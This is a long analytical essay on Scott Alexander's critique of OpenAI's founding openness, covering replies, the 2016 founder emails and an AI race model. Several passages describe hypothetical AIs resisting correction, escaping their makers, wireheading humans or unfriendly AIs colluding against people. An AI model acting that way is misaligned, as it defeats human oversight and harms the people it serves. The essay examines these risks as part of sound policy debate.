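Alexander argued that intelligence has advanced suddenly before. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only a few tens of thousands of years separate the spears from nuclear weapons. He invented a scale for how much evolutionary work a brain represents, with nematode worms at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. Lions often ate *Homo erectus*, but modern humans have to pass laws to avoid wiping out lions. He argued that an AI climbing this scale at a steady speed would seem fairly harmless until it was near the top, then very quickly surpass everybody.

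He also thought the limits on human intelligence were rather silly. Bigger brains would probably make people cleverer, but a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and neurons that grew faster might raise the risk of cancer. Computers have neither problem, so researchers might need to discover only a few basic principles, enough for an AI as clever as a cow. They could then reach human intelligence by setting the number of simulated neurons to 100 billion, and superintelligence by adding another zero. Alexander compared this to transport, where nobody invented a vehicle as fast as a person until nineteenth-century Britain, but one twice as fast followed only four years later.

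The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks. People got from spears to nuclear weapons over thousands of years, mostly by accumulating knowledge, with little change in their brains. But an AI wouldn't have to repeat that process, because it could start from what people have already written down.

In the comments on Slate Star Codex, a reader called Gbdub objected to the argument from scale, pointing out that blue whales have enormous brains but no space program, and that adding neurons to a cow might just produce a very clever cow. Alexander, replying to someone else, said that the step from rat to human differs in kind from the step from flatworm to rat. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that ten times as many neurons would be enough. Even if they were, simulating them would take at least ten times as much computing, and someone would have to pay for the machines.

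### Why testing might not be enough

Alexander argued that a fast takeoff would be much less frightening if the AI reliably did what people wanted, and he used Google Maps to show why it might not. Finding a route between two places is a fairly simple task, Google's best engineers have worked on it for years, and tens of millions of people try out the results every day. But the program still occasionally produces a route that involves driving off a cliff or walking across an ocean to reach the corner store. Google quietly patches these errors, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not let them correct it.

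An AI might resist correction even if it understood exactly what its programmers had meant, because it could have no reason to care. Alexander asks readers to imagine that aliens land, explain that they created humanity, and apologize for leaving out a gene that would have made people eat their children. The aliens want everyone to line up to receive it. People would fight them, however sincere the aliens were about their original plan.

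Google Maps is not a very good example of this, because sending a driver off a cliff is a mistake about the world, and a more intelligent program would make fewer such mistakes. Alexander needed an example of something that gets better at understanding the world while still pursuing the wrong goal, and he gave one in the comments. Natural selection favored animals that reproduced, and a desire for sex was enough to make flatworms, rats, cows and monkeys do it. Then humans became intelligent enough to invent contraceptives, which let people have sex without reproducing, a flaw nobody could have found by testing rats.

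Alexander added an illustration from Yudkowsky. If you ask a dog to make you as happy as it can, it will lick you. A person given the same request will buy you a present, and a superintelligence may open your skull and attach electrodes to your brain's pleasure center.

A reader named Daniel had argued to Alexander that open research would help with the control problem. If OpenAI built an AI as clever as a rat and found it full of dangerous bugs, Daniel wrote, publishing that result would warn everybody and give governments good evidence for regulating the whole field. Alexander replied that the worst bugs might not appear until the AI was intelligent enough to invent new things, when a warning would be too late.

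This is a strong reply, but it weakens Alexander's own argument. If tests on weak AIs can't reveal the faults of strong ones, Dr. Good's extra years of testing are less useful, and there is less to lose by giving up the lead. In the essay, Alexander acknowledged that it would be hard to test an AI at the level of a cow and expect it to stay stable as it became more intelligent. He still thought that a lot of deep thought and careful testing might prevent the disaster, and that open release would leave no time for either.

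### The harms that openness was meant to prevent

Accepting some risk of extinction might be worthwhile if the alternative were terrible enough. Alexander complained that he couldn't tell which terrible future OpenAI's founders had in mind, so he went through the possibilities.

Alexander considered the worry that one company might own an AI that everybody depends on. He compared this to Microsoft's position with Windows, when people were terrified for a while that the company would take over the internet. Apple and Google then overtook Microsoft, and anyone who disliked Windows could use Linux for free. He also considered whether AI might make the rich richer, but noted that software costs almost nothing to copy and that even a product as complicated as Google's search engine is free to use. He conceded that rich people might get premium AIs, but found it hard to treat that as comparable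 to the probable destruction of the human race.

He then considered a company that used AI to become extremely powerful. He expected the government to break it up or regulate it well before it became as strong as the government itself, since the government would probably notice a company with even a quarter of its power. A company could escape this only if its AI became able to defeat the American military before anyone could respond. But an AI that improves that quickly is going through a hard takeoff, and then publishing the research is dangerous for the reasons already given.

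That left the possibility of a company taking over the world in secret. Alexander would have preferred constitutional government, but he asked whether Google co-founder Larry Page would be such a bad ruler, with a superintelligent AI to help him and plenty for everyone. He also recalled that America, once the only country with nuclear weapons, mostly failed to press its advantage after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Russians stole the designs, and in Alexander's view things turned out more or less all right.

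Alexander's point about the military is the cleverest part of his argument, because it puts the founders in a dilemma. If AI develops slowly, the government can deal with a monopolist without OpenAI's help, and if it develops quickly, OpenAI's help may be fatal. The argument is weaker in the slow case. A government might come to depend on a company's AI so gradually that the company never visibly had a quarter of the government's power. The government might also prefer to share the company's power rather than break it up, or to own the AI itself. In Alexander's own parable, the feared monopolist was a country, which antitrust law can't restrain.

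Microsoft is also an awkward example for him. By his account, the government only kept threatening to break up the company, while competitors did the real damage. One thing that reassured him was Linux, which exists because programmers gave their work away, as OpenAI was proposing to do. He also told a reader that government regulation of AI research was probably still a bad idea at that stage. Alexander didn't explain why governments should be trusted to restrain companies but not to supervise research, though a person can consistently hold that view.

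Alexander also dismissed inequality too quickly. If AI does most of the work people are now paid to do, the income will go to whoever owns the AI and the computers it runs on, and a free copy of the software won't make up for lost wages.

Still, most of these harms are clearly less bad than extinction. A dictatorship that AI makes permanent is harder to compare with extinction. Every past tyranny has ended, but one with a superintelligent police force might not. Alexander's jokes about Larry Page don't address that possibility.

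The worry about concentrated power over AI has lasted. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) grants that many leaders of today's top laboratories are thoughtful people but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system." Alexander now takes the worry more seriously. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, he wrote that freely available AI could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs."

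### Research and finished systems

Alexander treats publishing research and publishing a working AI as the same thing. In his story of the race, Dr. Good releases the basic principles and Dr. Amoral downloads "the plans". Alexander then describes the choice as whether to open-source AI "findings". Two sections later, Dr. Amoral has downloaded a complete program and only has to flip a switch.

Alexander argued against the strongest version of openness on offer, and the founders were partly to blame. Levy's introduction to the interview, as copied by the blogger pbokelly (2015) in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers*, described a vow to make OpenAI's results public and its patents royalty-free. Altman went much further, promising that everyone would have "any of the work that we do", and Alexander quoted that promise.

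The difference matters most to the third premise, that somebody careless will be able to run what a laboratory publishes. A person who has read a scientific paper still needs data, skilled engineers and a great deal of computing to turn it into a powerful AI. If that takes two years and a fortune, the most careless rich laboratory sets the pace, rather than the most careless person, and that laboratory might well have discovered the same principles independently before long. Levy listed Google, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and even Toyota among the companies already scrambling to hire researchers.

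At the time, a reader called Ruben suggested that only the few who could afford enough hardware and electricity would be able to run the first superhuman AIs. Another reader answered that a single one would be enough to doom everybody. In an email quoted by Willison (2024), Sutskever described the danger as coming from somebody unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware", a description that fits far fewer people than every household in the world.

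Alexander later conceded much of the point in a footnote to the 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He explained that he and other critics had assumed AI would take the form of algorithms that could leak, and didn't know how much would depend on computing power, training and scale. If they had been right, anyone with a published AI could have improved it as a leading laboratory would. As things are, people can use a published AI but not build a better one, which he finds less frightening. He now describes himself as neutral on whether companies should release their trained systems.

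A narrower version of the argument still holds. A careful laboratory that publishes its research gives up some of its lead over well-funded rivals, equal to the time they would have needed to work out the same things alone. That may be only a few months. A few months hardly matter in a slow takeoff, but they could be most of the time anyone has for testing in a hard takeoff.

### An "act of desperation"

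Alexander ended the essay puzzled that Musk, Altman and Thiel had backed OpenAI even though they saw the danger that the backers in the parable had missed. He knew that people involved in OpenAI had read Bostrom and were deeply worried about AI. Above all, he hoped they were smarter than he was and knew something he didn't. Failing that, he hoped they had made a simple mistake, since they were the sort of people who correct their mistakes.

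After talking to some people in the field, whom he didn't name, Alexander feared that competition was heating up. He had the impression that several teams led by Dr. Amorals were moving faster than anyone had expected, and he couldn't see how a Dr. Good could keep up with them and still be careful. Seen this way, OpenAI looked "more like an act of desperation", a gamble by people who would otherwise lose. If openness won over academics and open-source programmers, Dr. Good might pull ahead and have time for at least some safety research. Alexander said he wouldn't second-guess people who were better informed. He asked only that they not skimp on safety research and that they have some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

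If Alexander was right about the competition, his case against openness is weaker. In his argument, open release is dangerous because it makes Dr. Good lose the race, but that matters less if Dr. Good would probably lose anyway. Suppose Dr. Amoral had a 90 percent chance of finishing first even if OpenAI kept everything secret. Openness could then raise that figure by at most 10 points, and a gamble that gave Dr. Good a better chance might be worth taking. Alexander didn't try to work out whether open release would improve Dr. Good's chances.

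Alexander made clear in the comments that he did not object to a new laboratory as such. He would have been "pretty happy" with OpenAI if it had worked in secret to build as big a lead as possible, and used none of its discoveries until it was fairly sure they were safe. He was scared because people who understood the danger had apparently felt driven to do the opposite. He took this as a sign that humanity might blunder into extinction because cooperating was too hard. He closed with a passage by the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge, who had watched the Second World War begin and compared it to sleepwalking.

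## Replies in defence of openness, in public and in private

Alexander's argument is most worrying if AI improves too fast for anyone to react. Some defenders of openness thought it wouldn't improve that fast, and some thought secrecy was the greater danger. OpenAI's founders responded differently in private. About two weeks after the essay appeared, Ilya Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Brockman that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

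### Slow progress and secret projects

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who was promoting a petition for openness about how AI works and what people use it for, wrote a detailed public reply. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) argued that the first human-level AI would need more computing power than all but a few institutions could muster. Whoever won the race to build it would already be using that power fairly efficiently, so the AI couldn't suddenly become much more capable by finding more machines or wasting less of what it had. He added that it would also need new knowledge, which it could gain only by interacting with the world, and that this takes time. His argument about knowledge is a good one for medicine, where even a brilliant AI has to wait for the results of a drug trial. It is weaker for mathematics and for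 programming, the skill an AI would need most to improve itself, because a computer can check many of the answers in those fields itself.

Hibbard also questioned whether researchers could easily scale up an artificial brain, which Alexander had compared to adding another zero to the number of neurons. Mammal brains vary in volume by a factor of about 10,000. But according to Hibbard, their network diameter, roughly the number of connections a signal crosses between one neuron and another, stays at about 2.6 because each neuron in a larger brain has more connections.

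A rough calculation shows how many more connections a brain might need if it had ten times as many neurons. If the wiring is random and each neuron has k connections, a signal can reach about k^d neurons in d steps, so a brain with N neurons needs k to be about N^(1/d). If d is 2.6, ten times as many neurons means about 2.4 times as many connections per neuron, and about 24 times as many in total. That is expensive, but a rich company might still pay for it, and an AI doesn't have to be wired like a mammal.

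Hibbard admitted that open source might help Dr. Amoral, but he thought that an AI needing so much hardware and contact with the world would be hard to hide. He expected that if the public overwhelmingly demanded transparency, governments would find the secret projects, with help from AI, and stop them. This would work only if governments wanted to stop such projects, including their own. And if large projects are hard to hide, secret ones are less of a danger than Hibbard feared. He could answer that a government may know that a data center exists without knowing what the AI inside it is for.

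Hibbard's main concern was what people would use AI for. Many internet services are free because their clients pay to persuade the users to buy something or vote for somebody. Hibbard expected future AI to slip persuasion into ordinary conversation and create subtle peer pressure, until it could control society. He feared this outcome most because it would follow so naturally from what companies were already doing. Alexander had trusted the government to pass regulations against people who used AI to exploit others. Hibbard replied that AI is so complicated that companies could easily capture the regulators unless an informed public was watching. His example was Volkswagen, which hid behind trade secrecy while its emissions software did something different from what the company claimed.

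He also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was really good. This is a serious problem for Alexander, who wanted Dr. Good to have a long lead and years alone with a very powerful technology. But the Volkswagen case is a better argument for inspection than for open release. An independent engineer with the right to read the software could have caught the company without publishing any of the code. Publishing it would have been fairly safe anyway, because emissions software can't be used to destroy the world.

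### Many AIs or a few

Hibbard's defence of openness conflicts with the founders'. Musk and Altman wanted many AIs, and Alexander had agreed that a slow takeoff would probably produce them. Hibbard thought a slow takeoff would produce a few large ones. He expected that only a few institutions could afford the first human-level AIs, and that these AIs would earn money to pay for more intelligence, which would earn more money. In his view, openness would help the public supervise the few owners, but it wouldn't give everyone an AI that could compete with theirs.

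One commenter on LessWrong defended a more modest version of the founders' position, writing that anyone who considers a hard takeoff unlikely should probably prefer lots of slightly superhuman AIs to a single one. This is reasonable, because a slightly superhuman AI with no rivals could still do a lot of damage, and rivals of similar ability might stop it. But having rivals wouldn't help if all of the AIs were unfriendly. One member imagined a deal between an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible and another that wanted as few pencil heads as possible. The two could cooperate without leaving any room for humans.

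Another LessWrong commenter doubted that good AIs could stop bad ones, even if most AIs were good. Some attacks may have no defence, and many defences take far more resources than the attack. A bomber can choose the least protected building, while the defenders have to guard them all. Altman had reassured Levy that most people are good, but that helps only if the good majority has the resources to protect everything.

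Ben Goertzel, who co-founded the open-source AI project OpenCog in 2008, thought openness would improve the AI itself. In *OpenAI — quick thoughts*, he called OpenAI "a Very Good Thing" and agreed with its founders that open source was the best practical route to safety. He disagreed with Bostrom and didn't discuss Alexander's essay.

Goertzel explained more of his reasoning in March 2016 on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. He wrote that companies had done better than open-source programmers at refining user interfaces, but that open-source programmers were good at complex, technically subtle work, such as the core of an operating system. He thought that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can, was more like the second kind of work. He argued that an open project would attract a diverse group of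 smart people and was much more likely to produce a robust and beneficial AGI.

A diverse group may well find faults that a single company would miss, but this only helps to produce one good version of the program. Alexander was worried about the worst version anybody might run. Linux's maintainers can reject a bad change, but they can't stop someone else from making it to a copy. Goertzel was also open about his own interest. He hoped that OpenAI might one day put money and staff into OpenCog, which he called very promising in his "biased" opinion.

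### Objections from Alexander's readers

Some commenters on Slate Star Codex thought that Alexander had mistaken an ordinary laboratory for something more dramatic. One of them, quiot, an academic AI researcher who knew many of the people involved, expected them to carry on with everyday research, such as recognizing cats, translating languages and playing Atari games. Universities and companies already published much of this work, and many researchers disliked keeping secrets. Apple, which did keep secrets, reportedly had trouble hiring them. Quiot added that open release had more mundane safety benefits, since nobody would want an expensive self-driving car to notice more obstacles than a cheap one.

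A reader called Nebu replied that Altman and Musk had said they expected OpenAI to develop superhuman AI, so it was fair to ask what they would do with it. Quiot made a good case for openness about the AI of 2015 but gave no guidance on when openness would stop being safe.

Another commenter, Salem, argued that intelligence isn't the same as power, and was more afraid of a mugger with a knife than of Stephen Hawking. Salem reasoned that an AI can act only through the things people connect it to, so distributing AI widely was an excellent way to reduce the risk. Another reader, Nathan, also doubted that an AI could come to rule the world just by thinking, but pointed out that the same premise supports the opposite conclusion. If an AI is only as dangerous as its connections, it's better for few people to have one, because somebody is then less likely to connect it to something dangerous.

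Salem's premise is doubtful too, because an AI on the internet can communicate with people and pay them to do things. Another reader, Evan, cited Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who had made a billion dollars by thinking, coding and sending emails.

A commenter called Chris proposed a compromise in which OpenAI would publish its research for now, so that nobody got too far ahead with weaker AI, and stop publishing if a fast takeoff began to look likely. Chris was particularly worried about the American military, and thought that doing more research was the best way to find out how fast a takeoff would be. Arndt mostly agreed but doubted that people would stop in time.

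The following summer, Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a compromise in *Clopen AI* (2016), under which openness would depend on the kind of information rather than the date. ("Clopen" is a mathematical term for a set that is both open and closed.) She thought that complete openness and complete secrecy both seemed "really bad". She argued that researchers need to share papers and data, and that this is less dangerous than sharing code because it is hard to reconstruct a working program from a paper. In her view, releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it, and it might copy itself all over the internet.

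Krakovna suggested that developers could publish the code that defines an AI's objective and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving that objective. The public could then check whether the objective reflected society's values. The proposal cleverly separates Hibbard's demand for oversight from open release, but it assumes that an AI will pursue the goals its makers trained it to pursue. Alexander's example of contraception shows why it might not.

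### The emails of 2 January 2016

By then, OpenAI's founders had privately agreed on something close to Chris's proposal, after Demis Hassabis sent Musk Alexander's essay. Hassabis ran DeepMind, a competing AI laboratory in London that Google had bought in 2014. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Hassabis noted that Musk, Altman and others had been praising open-source AI in interviews, and warned that it was no "panacea" for the safety problem. He wrote that there were many good arguments that their approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay for some of the more obvious ones, mentioned other important considerations without listing them, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

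Musk forwarded Hassabis's email to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman six minutes after receiving it. Sutskever replied that the essay was about a hard takeoff. If one happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. Sutskever didn't dispute this argument. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was definitely right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later, 59 minutes after Hassabis had written to him.

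Sutskever's summary of Alexander's essay is mostly fair, but "unscrupulous" is the wrong word. Alexander was afraid of careless people. A laboratory with excellent motives can be careless, but Sutskever's version puts the danger entirely outside OpenAI.

His plan also has the same weakness as Chris's, because it requires OpenAI to notice in time that it is getting close. In Alexander's hard-takeoff scenario, the last good chance for testing might come when the best AI is only as clever as a cow. By then, OpenAI might already have published the basic principles to attract staff. The plan makes more sense if AI develops slowly, but Sutskever was answering an essay about what happens if it develops quickly.

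The exchange shows that Sutskever and Musk accepted an important part of the criticism, since they expected OpenAI would eventually have to withhold its science. Three weeks earlier, Altman had publicly promised to share everything. The launch post and Karpathy had been more cautious, but anyone who took Altman at his word, as Alexander did, misunderstood what at least two of the founders intended. Alexander had also hoped for a process for deciding what to withhold, but Sutskever didn't say in his email who would decide.

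Sutskever's reason for sharing in the meantime was recruitment, which also differs from the reason the founders gave in public. He didn't answer the concern about an unscrupulous builder as Musk and Altman had answered Levy's question about Dr. Evil. This isn't strong evidence that he rejected their public argument, because he was writing a quick note to colleagues who already knew it.

The emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, complaining that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business*, 2024). OpenAI (2024) responded on 5 March with a post by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Schulman and Zaremba, who used the exchange to argue that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The main text cuts Sutskever's sentence off just before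 the remark about recruitment, but OpenAI released the rest of the email with the post.

OpenAI had blacked out the name of the person who sent Musk the essay. The name, Hassabis, appeared in 2026, when the thread became a defence exhibit in the trial of Musk v. Altman. OpenAI published the emails because they helped its case, but the wording of Sutskever's reply is the same in the court's copy. Musk's one-word answer five minutes later shows that Sutskever had told him plainly about the policy and that Musk had raised no objection, though not that he had thought hard about it.

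Hassabis had his own reasons for wanting OpenAI to be less open. On the day of the launch, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. If openness helped OpenAI recruit, DeepMind would benefit from OpenAI giving it up. Secrecy also tends to favor whoever is ahead, and OpenAI had just started. The warning could still be right, and Alexander, who had no laboratory to protect, had made the argument first. But DeepMind was publishing code too. In March 2016 Hibbard, who knew nothing of the email, praised its team for making their "amazing work open source".

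## The warning that a new lab would intensify a race

Even if OpenAI had kept all its work secret, it would still have been one more laboratory trying to build powerful AI before the others. In December 2015 Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student, told Wired that the case for OpenAI was not yet "open-and-shut", and that companies in a race may skip precautions.

Brundage was undecided about OpenAI, and he later went to work there. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he stayed for more than six years and was its senior adviser on AGI readiness when he resigned in 2024 and OpenAI disbanded his team. He thought neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for AGI. Lawfare's *Miles Brundage* lists him as the founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. His career isn't good evidence that he had stopped worrying about a race, because someone who thinks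 racing companies skip precautions has a reason to join one and argue for precautions.

A rule against releasing dangerous work would not have answered his concern. Altman proposed such a rule to Musk in an email on 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, which OpenAI later published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this requirement. That might have reassured Alexander, who said he could have been fairly happy with a secretive OpenAI. But the rule covered only what OpenAI released, not how fast it could build something dangerous or how its competitors would react, so Slate Star Codex's Dr. Good would still have to outrun Dr. Amoral even if nobody published.

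A new laboratory could do harm by bringing powerful AI sooner, leaving less time for alignment research, or by making existing laboratories less careful. The LessWrong commenter who doubted that OpenAI would speed up Friendly AI relative to AI as a whole was worried about time. The one who thought its founders were intent on avoiding an arms race hoped for more care and would have accepted some extra speed to get it. Both could have been right, but losing a year late in a race is probably worse than losing one early, because late in the race researchers can test something close to the real system.

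### How competition reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, which Alexander's argument resembles, is a model entirely about how much care teams take when building AI. Armstrong and colleagues published it in October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, and it concerns no particular laboratory. In it, the team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI. The model's parameters are the number of teams (n), the greatest ability a team can have (μ), and the enmity between teams (e).

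A team that drops a precaution takes a pointless risk if it would have won anyway. With more teams, each is less likely to be in that position, so each has less reason to keep the precaution. Every team can reason this way, and if they all start with the same information, they all become less safe and none gets closer to winning.

How far they go depends on what they know about one another. The paper gives the chance of disaster in three cases:

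- **No team knows any team's ability, including its own.** The chance is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.
- **Each team knows only its own ability.** Let k stand for en − e + 1. A team with ability x chooses a safety level of x/k, or 1 if that is lower. The chance of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ is less than k, and k^n/((n + 1)μ^n) otherwise.
- **Every team knows every team's ability.** The chance is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is less than e. Otherwise it is that amount plus (μ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n).

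With two teams, e at 1 and μ at 2, the largest possible gap in ability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. If neither team knows anything about ability, both choose complete safety because μ equals en, and there is no disaster. If each team knows only its own ability, k is 2 and the chance of disaster is 2²/(3 × 2²), or 33 percent. If both abilities are common knowledge, the chance is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42 percent. The table adds more teams and keeps everything else the same.

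| Teams | No team knows any ability | Each knows its own | All abilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

In the first and last columns, Armstrong and colleagues found that adding a team never makes the race safer. In the middle column, it can make the race safer if ability matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and the winner of a crowded race is seldom weak. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, for example, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and about 1 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues still advise encouraging groups to merge. They recommend dividing a team only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow forget how able the others are.

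More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's ability, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Learning about rivals' ability as well as their own usually makes the race more dangerous still, although it can make it safer when enmity is low and ability matters little. Competitors could learn a good deal about OpenAI's ability from the list of researchers and the billion dollars in pledges it announced at launch, and they would learn more if it published its results. In this model, a lab that kept quiet about its strength would do less harm, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Bostrom later wrote a separate paper on how openness affects competition.

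### What the model takes for granted

Nobody knows the value of μ or e for real laboratories, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The direction of the result also depends on strong assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the first AI will be so powerful that a team that comes second gains nothing except any satisfaction it takes in its rival's success. This is close to assuming a hard takeoff. If AI improves slowly and several companies can sell good products, a team that is a few months behind hasn't lost much and has less reason to drop its precautions to catch up. Musk and Altman hoped for a world with many AIs of similar power, which would have no single winner.

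The model also rests on the assumption that every precaution slows development. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, a reader objected that developers will need to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to work in the real world. The objection applies to keeping a self-driving car from hitting things, but it applies less to precautions against something that has never happened, such as an AI escaping from its makers, because leaving them out doesn't make the product worse to use. The same reader wanted to add a government regulator to the model. A regulator who enforced the same minimum level of safety on every team could stop them from cutting precautions to get ahead.

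In the model, any team can also make its AI completely safe by working slowly enough. But if the control problem is very hard, even a team with no rivals might fail. Competition would then do less damage, because the chance of success was already lower. Someone who thought DeepMind would probably fail on its own had less reason to worry about giving it a competitor and more to worry about the control problem.

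The model's most awkward assumption for judging OpenAI is that the teams differ only in ability. They have the same enmity and the same attitude to disaster, so none is more conscientious than the others. OpenAI's founders thought their laboratory would be more conscientious than Google, and the model can't show that they were wrong because it doesn't allow for that difference. It shows only that equally conscientious teams can still push one another into taking risks.

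Finally, the extra team in the model has a randomly drawn ability and takes no researchers from the existing teams. OpenAI hired researchers who would otherwise have worked at Google or a university. Hiring a good researcher away from the leading laboratory strengthens the newcomer and weakens the leader, so the gap between them shrinks by more than the newcomer gains. In the model, a smaller gap reduces safety when abilities are known.

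### Hoffman's objection

The fullest statement of the worry came more than a year after the launch. Hoffman published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on 3 April 2017, shortly after Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Hoffman wrote that DeepMind had been widely regarded as the most advanced AI laboratory, and that with a comfortable lead it could stop and check its work if it seemed about to do something really dangerous. Hoffman argued that OpenAI, now a credible competitor close behind, made DeepMind more dangerous than it had been before. Hoffman treated the sharing of results, which helped other competitors catch up, as an additional problem.

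Hoffman attributed the danger to mistrust. One team fears that the other will release an unsafe superintelligence, so it skips some safety work to get there first. The other team, which trusts itself more than its rival, sees the rival rushing and hurries out an AI that is probably safe but that it hasn't finished checking. Both teams might be sincere. Hoffman's account goes beyond the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the level of enmity never changes, because it includes haste causing mistrust, which then causes more haste.

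The post makes a weaker claim than its title. Hoffman thought the race mattered only if OpenAI and DeepMind were doing work relevant to superintelligence, and considered it more likely that they largely weren't. In that case, OpenAI's main fault was drawing money and attention away from groups such as MIRI. Hoffman also expected that this opinion might change a lot after publication. Hoffman was more definite about other people's views, and reported finding nobody in the AI-risk community who would defend OpenAI "as conceived" as their own opinion, but several people defended it in replies to the post within two days.

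### Whether the race had already begun

One commenter replied that Hoffman was wrong about who was competing. If OpenAI counted as a serious competitor, then so did Facebook's and Google's own research groups, and probably Microsoft and Baidu, the Chinese search company. All of them were older than OpenAI. The commenter could not think of a sensible way to define a race that included only DeepMind and OpenAI.

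This makes a large difference in the model. A lone team has no reason to take risks because it has no competitors. In the table's last column, adding a second team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 42 percent, while adding a sixth raises it by less than 5 percentage points. Hoffman was describing the arrival of a second team, and the commenter was describing the arrival of a sixth or seventh. An increase of five points would still be terrible if the disaster were human extinction, but it would be much harder to single OpenAI out for blame.

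Hoffman partly conceded the point, writing that DeepMind might not be such a big deal and that its head, Demis Hassabis, might just be very good at self-promotion. Hoffman added that Open Philanthropy had also seen DeepMind as the only other serious organization. In a later comment, Hoffman said that if OpenAI wasn't going to be a standout laboratory, its main effect was to absorb unjustified "buzz", since its researchers would presumably be doing AI research somewhere else. This drops most of the argument that OpenAI would intensify a race, but it also weakens the case for OpenAI, because a laboratory with too little influence to speed up the others probably couldn't make them more careful either.

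Andrew Schreiber accepted that there was an arms race but blamed it much more on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, than on OpenAI. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and it later won 60 games in a row against professionals. Schreiber argued that Go is a much deeper part of Chinese, Japanese and Korean culture than chess is of Western culture, and that governments there wouldn't let DeepMind humiliate them again so easily. Another commenter added that AlphaGo was cited directly in a Korean AI investment program. DeepMind began work on AlphaGo before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI can't have provoked it. The AlphaGo case is good evidence that a race would have happened without OpenAI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI added nothing to it. If anything, it suggests that one lab's success can prompt a lot of investment elsewhere.

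OpenAI's founders had also believed there was a race. According to Time's *Elon Musk*, Musk worried after Google bought DeepMind in 2014 that Google wouldn't take safety seriously, and he helped found OpenAI to counter its dominance. He testified to the same purpose in April 2026 (Slashdot, *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*). By then Musk was suing OpenAI and had an interest in how the court saw its origins, but his earlier private messages are consistent with his testimony. PYMNTS's *The Existential Question Behind the Musk-OpenAI Drama* quotes him telling Altman and Brockman to hire the best people in the world, "whatever it takes". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

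These messages support the reply that OpenAI didn't start the race. But they count heavily against the LessWrong commenter's hope that its founders wanted to avoid one, because Musk was plainly trying to win. They also suggest that e was high, since in the model, competitors have the most reason to cut safety when they think a rival's victory would be terrible. Alexander later wrote on Astral Codex Ten that an AI race was "the one thing everyone was trying to avoid in the early 2010s". That may have been true of the people he knew, but OpenAI's founders decided to enter the race.

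### Whether a careful laboratory makes the others careful

Paul Christiano, who was working on alignment at OpenAI but speaking only for himself, gave Hoffman the best reply. He agreed that coordinating N + 1 groups is generally harder than coordinating N, but thought Hoffman had greatly overstated the effect. He found it nearly as plausible that an additional group with good enough intentions would improve coordination. He also asked what Hoffman would have done in Musk's position, arguing that someone who expected Google and DeepMind to act destructively would hardly decide that another competitor makes things worse and leave AI to them, hoping for the best. In his view, the real disagreement was over whether OpenAI would be more committed than the others to making AI go well.

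In the model, when no team knows its own or any other team's ability, the chance of disaster depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. A third team therefore makes the race safer only if its arrival lowers everyone's enmity by more than a third, and a sixth team only if it lowers it by more than a sixth. Reductions of that size are conceivable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects, and a nonprofit might find some of these easier than a company would. Christiano said it was important for OpenAI to get along well with the established laboratories, but Musk's messages about DeepMind were not encouraging.

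Another hope was that OpenAI would change what AI researchers considered good practice. Jeffrey Ladish argued that whoever builds AGI must have taken safety research seriously, and that MIRI and FHI couldn't bring this about by themselves because they produced nothing as credible to AI researchers as real advances in the field, which OpenAI could produce. This is a plausible account of how scientists come to respect one another, but the same advances that would make other laboratories listen to OpenAI would also make them want to catch up with it. If OpenAI fell behind, it would put less pressure on its competitors, but they would have less reason to care what it thought about safety.

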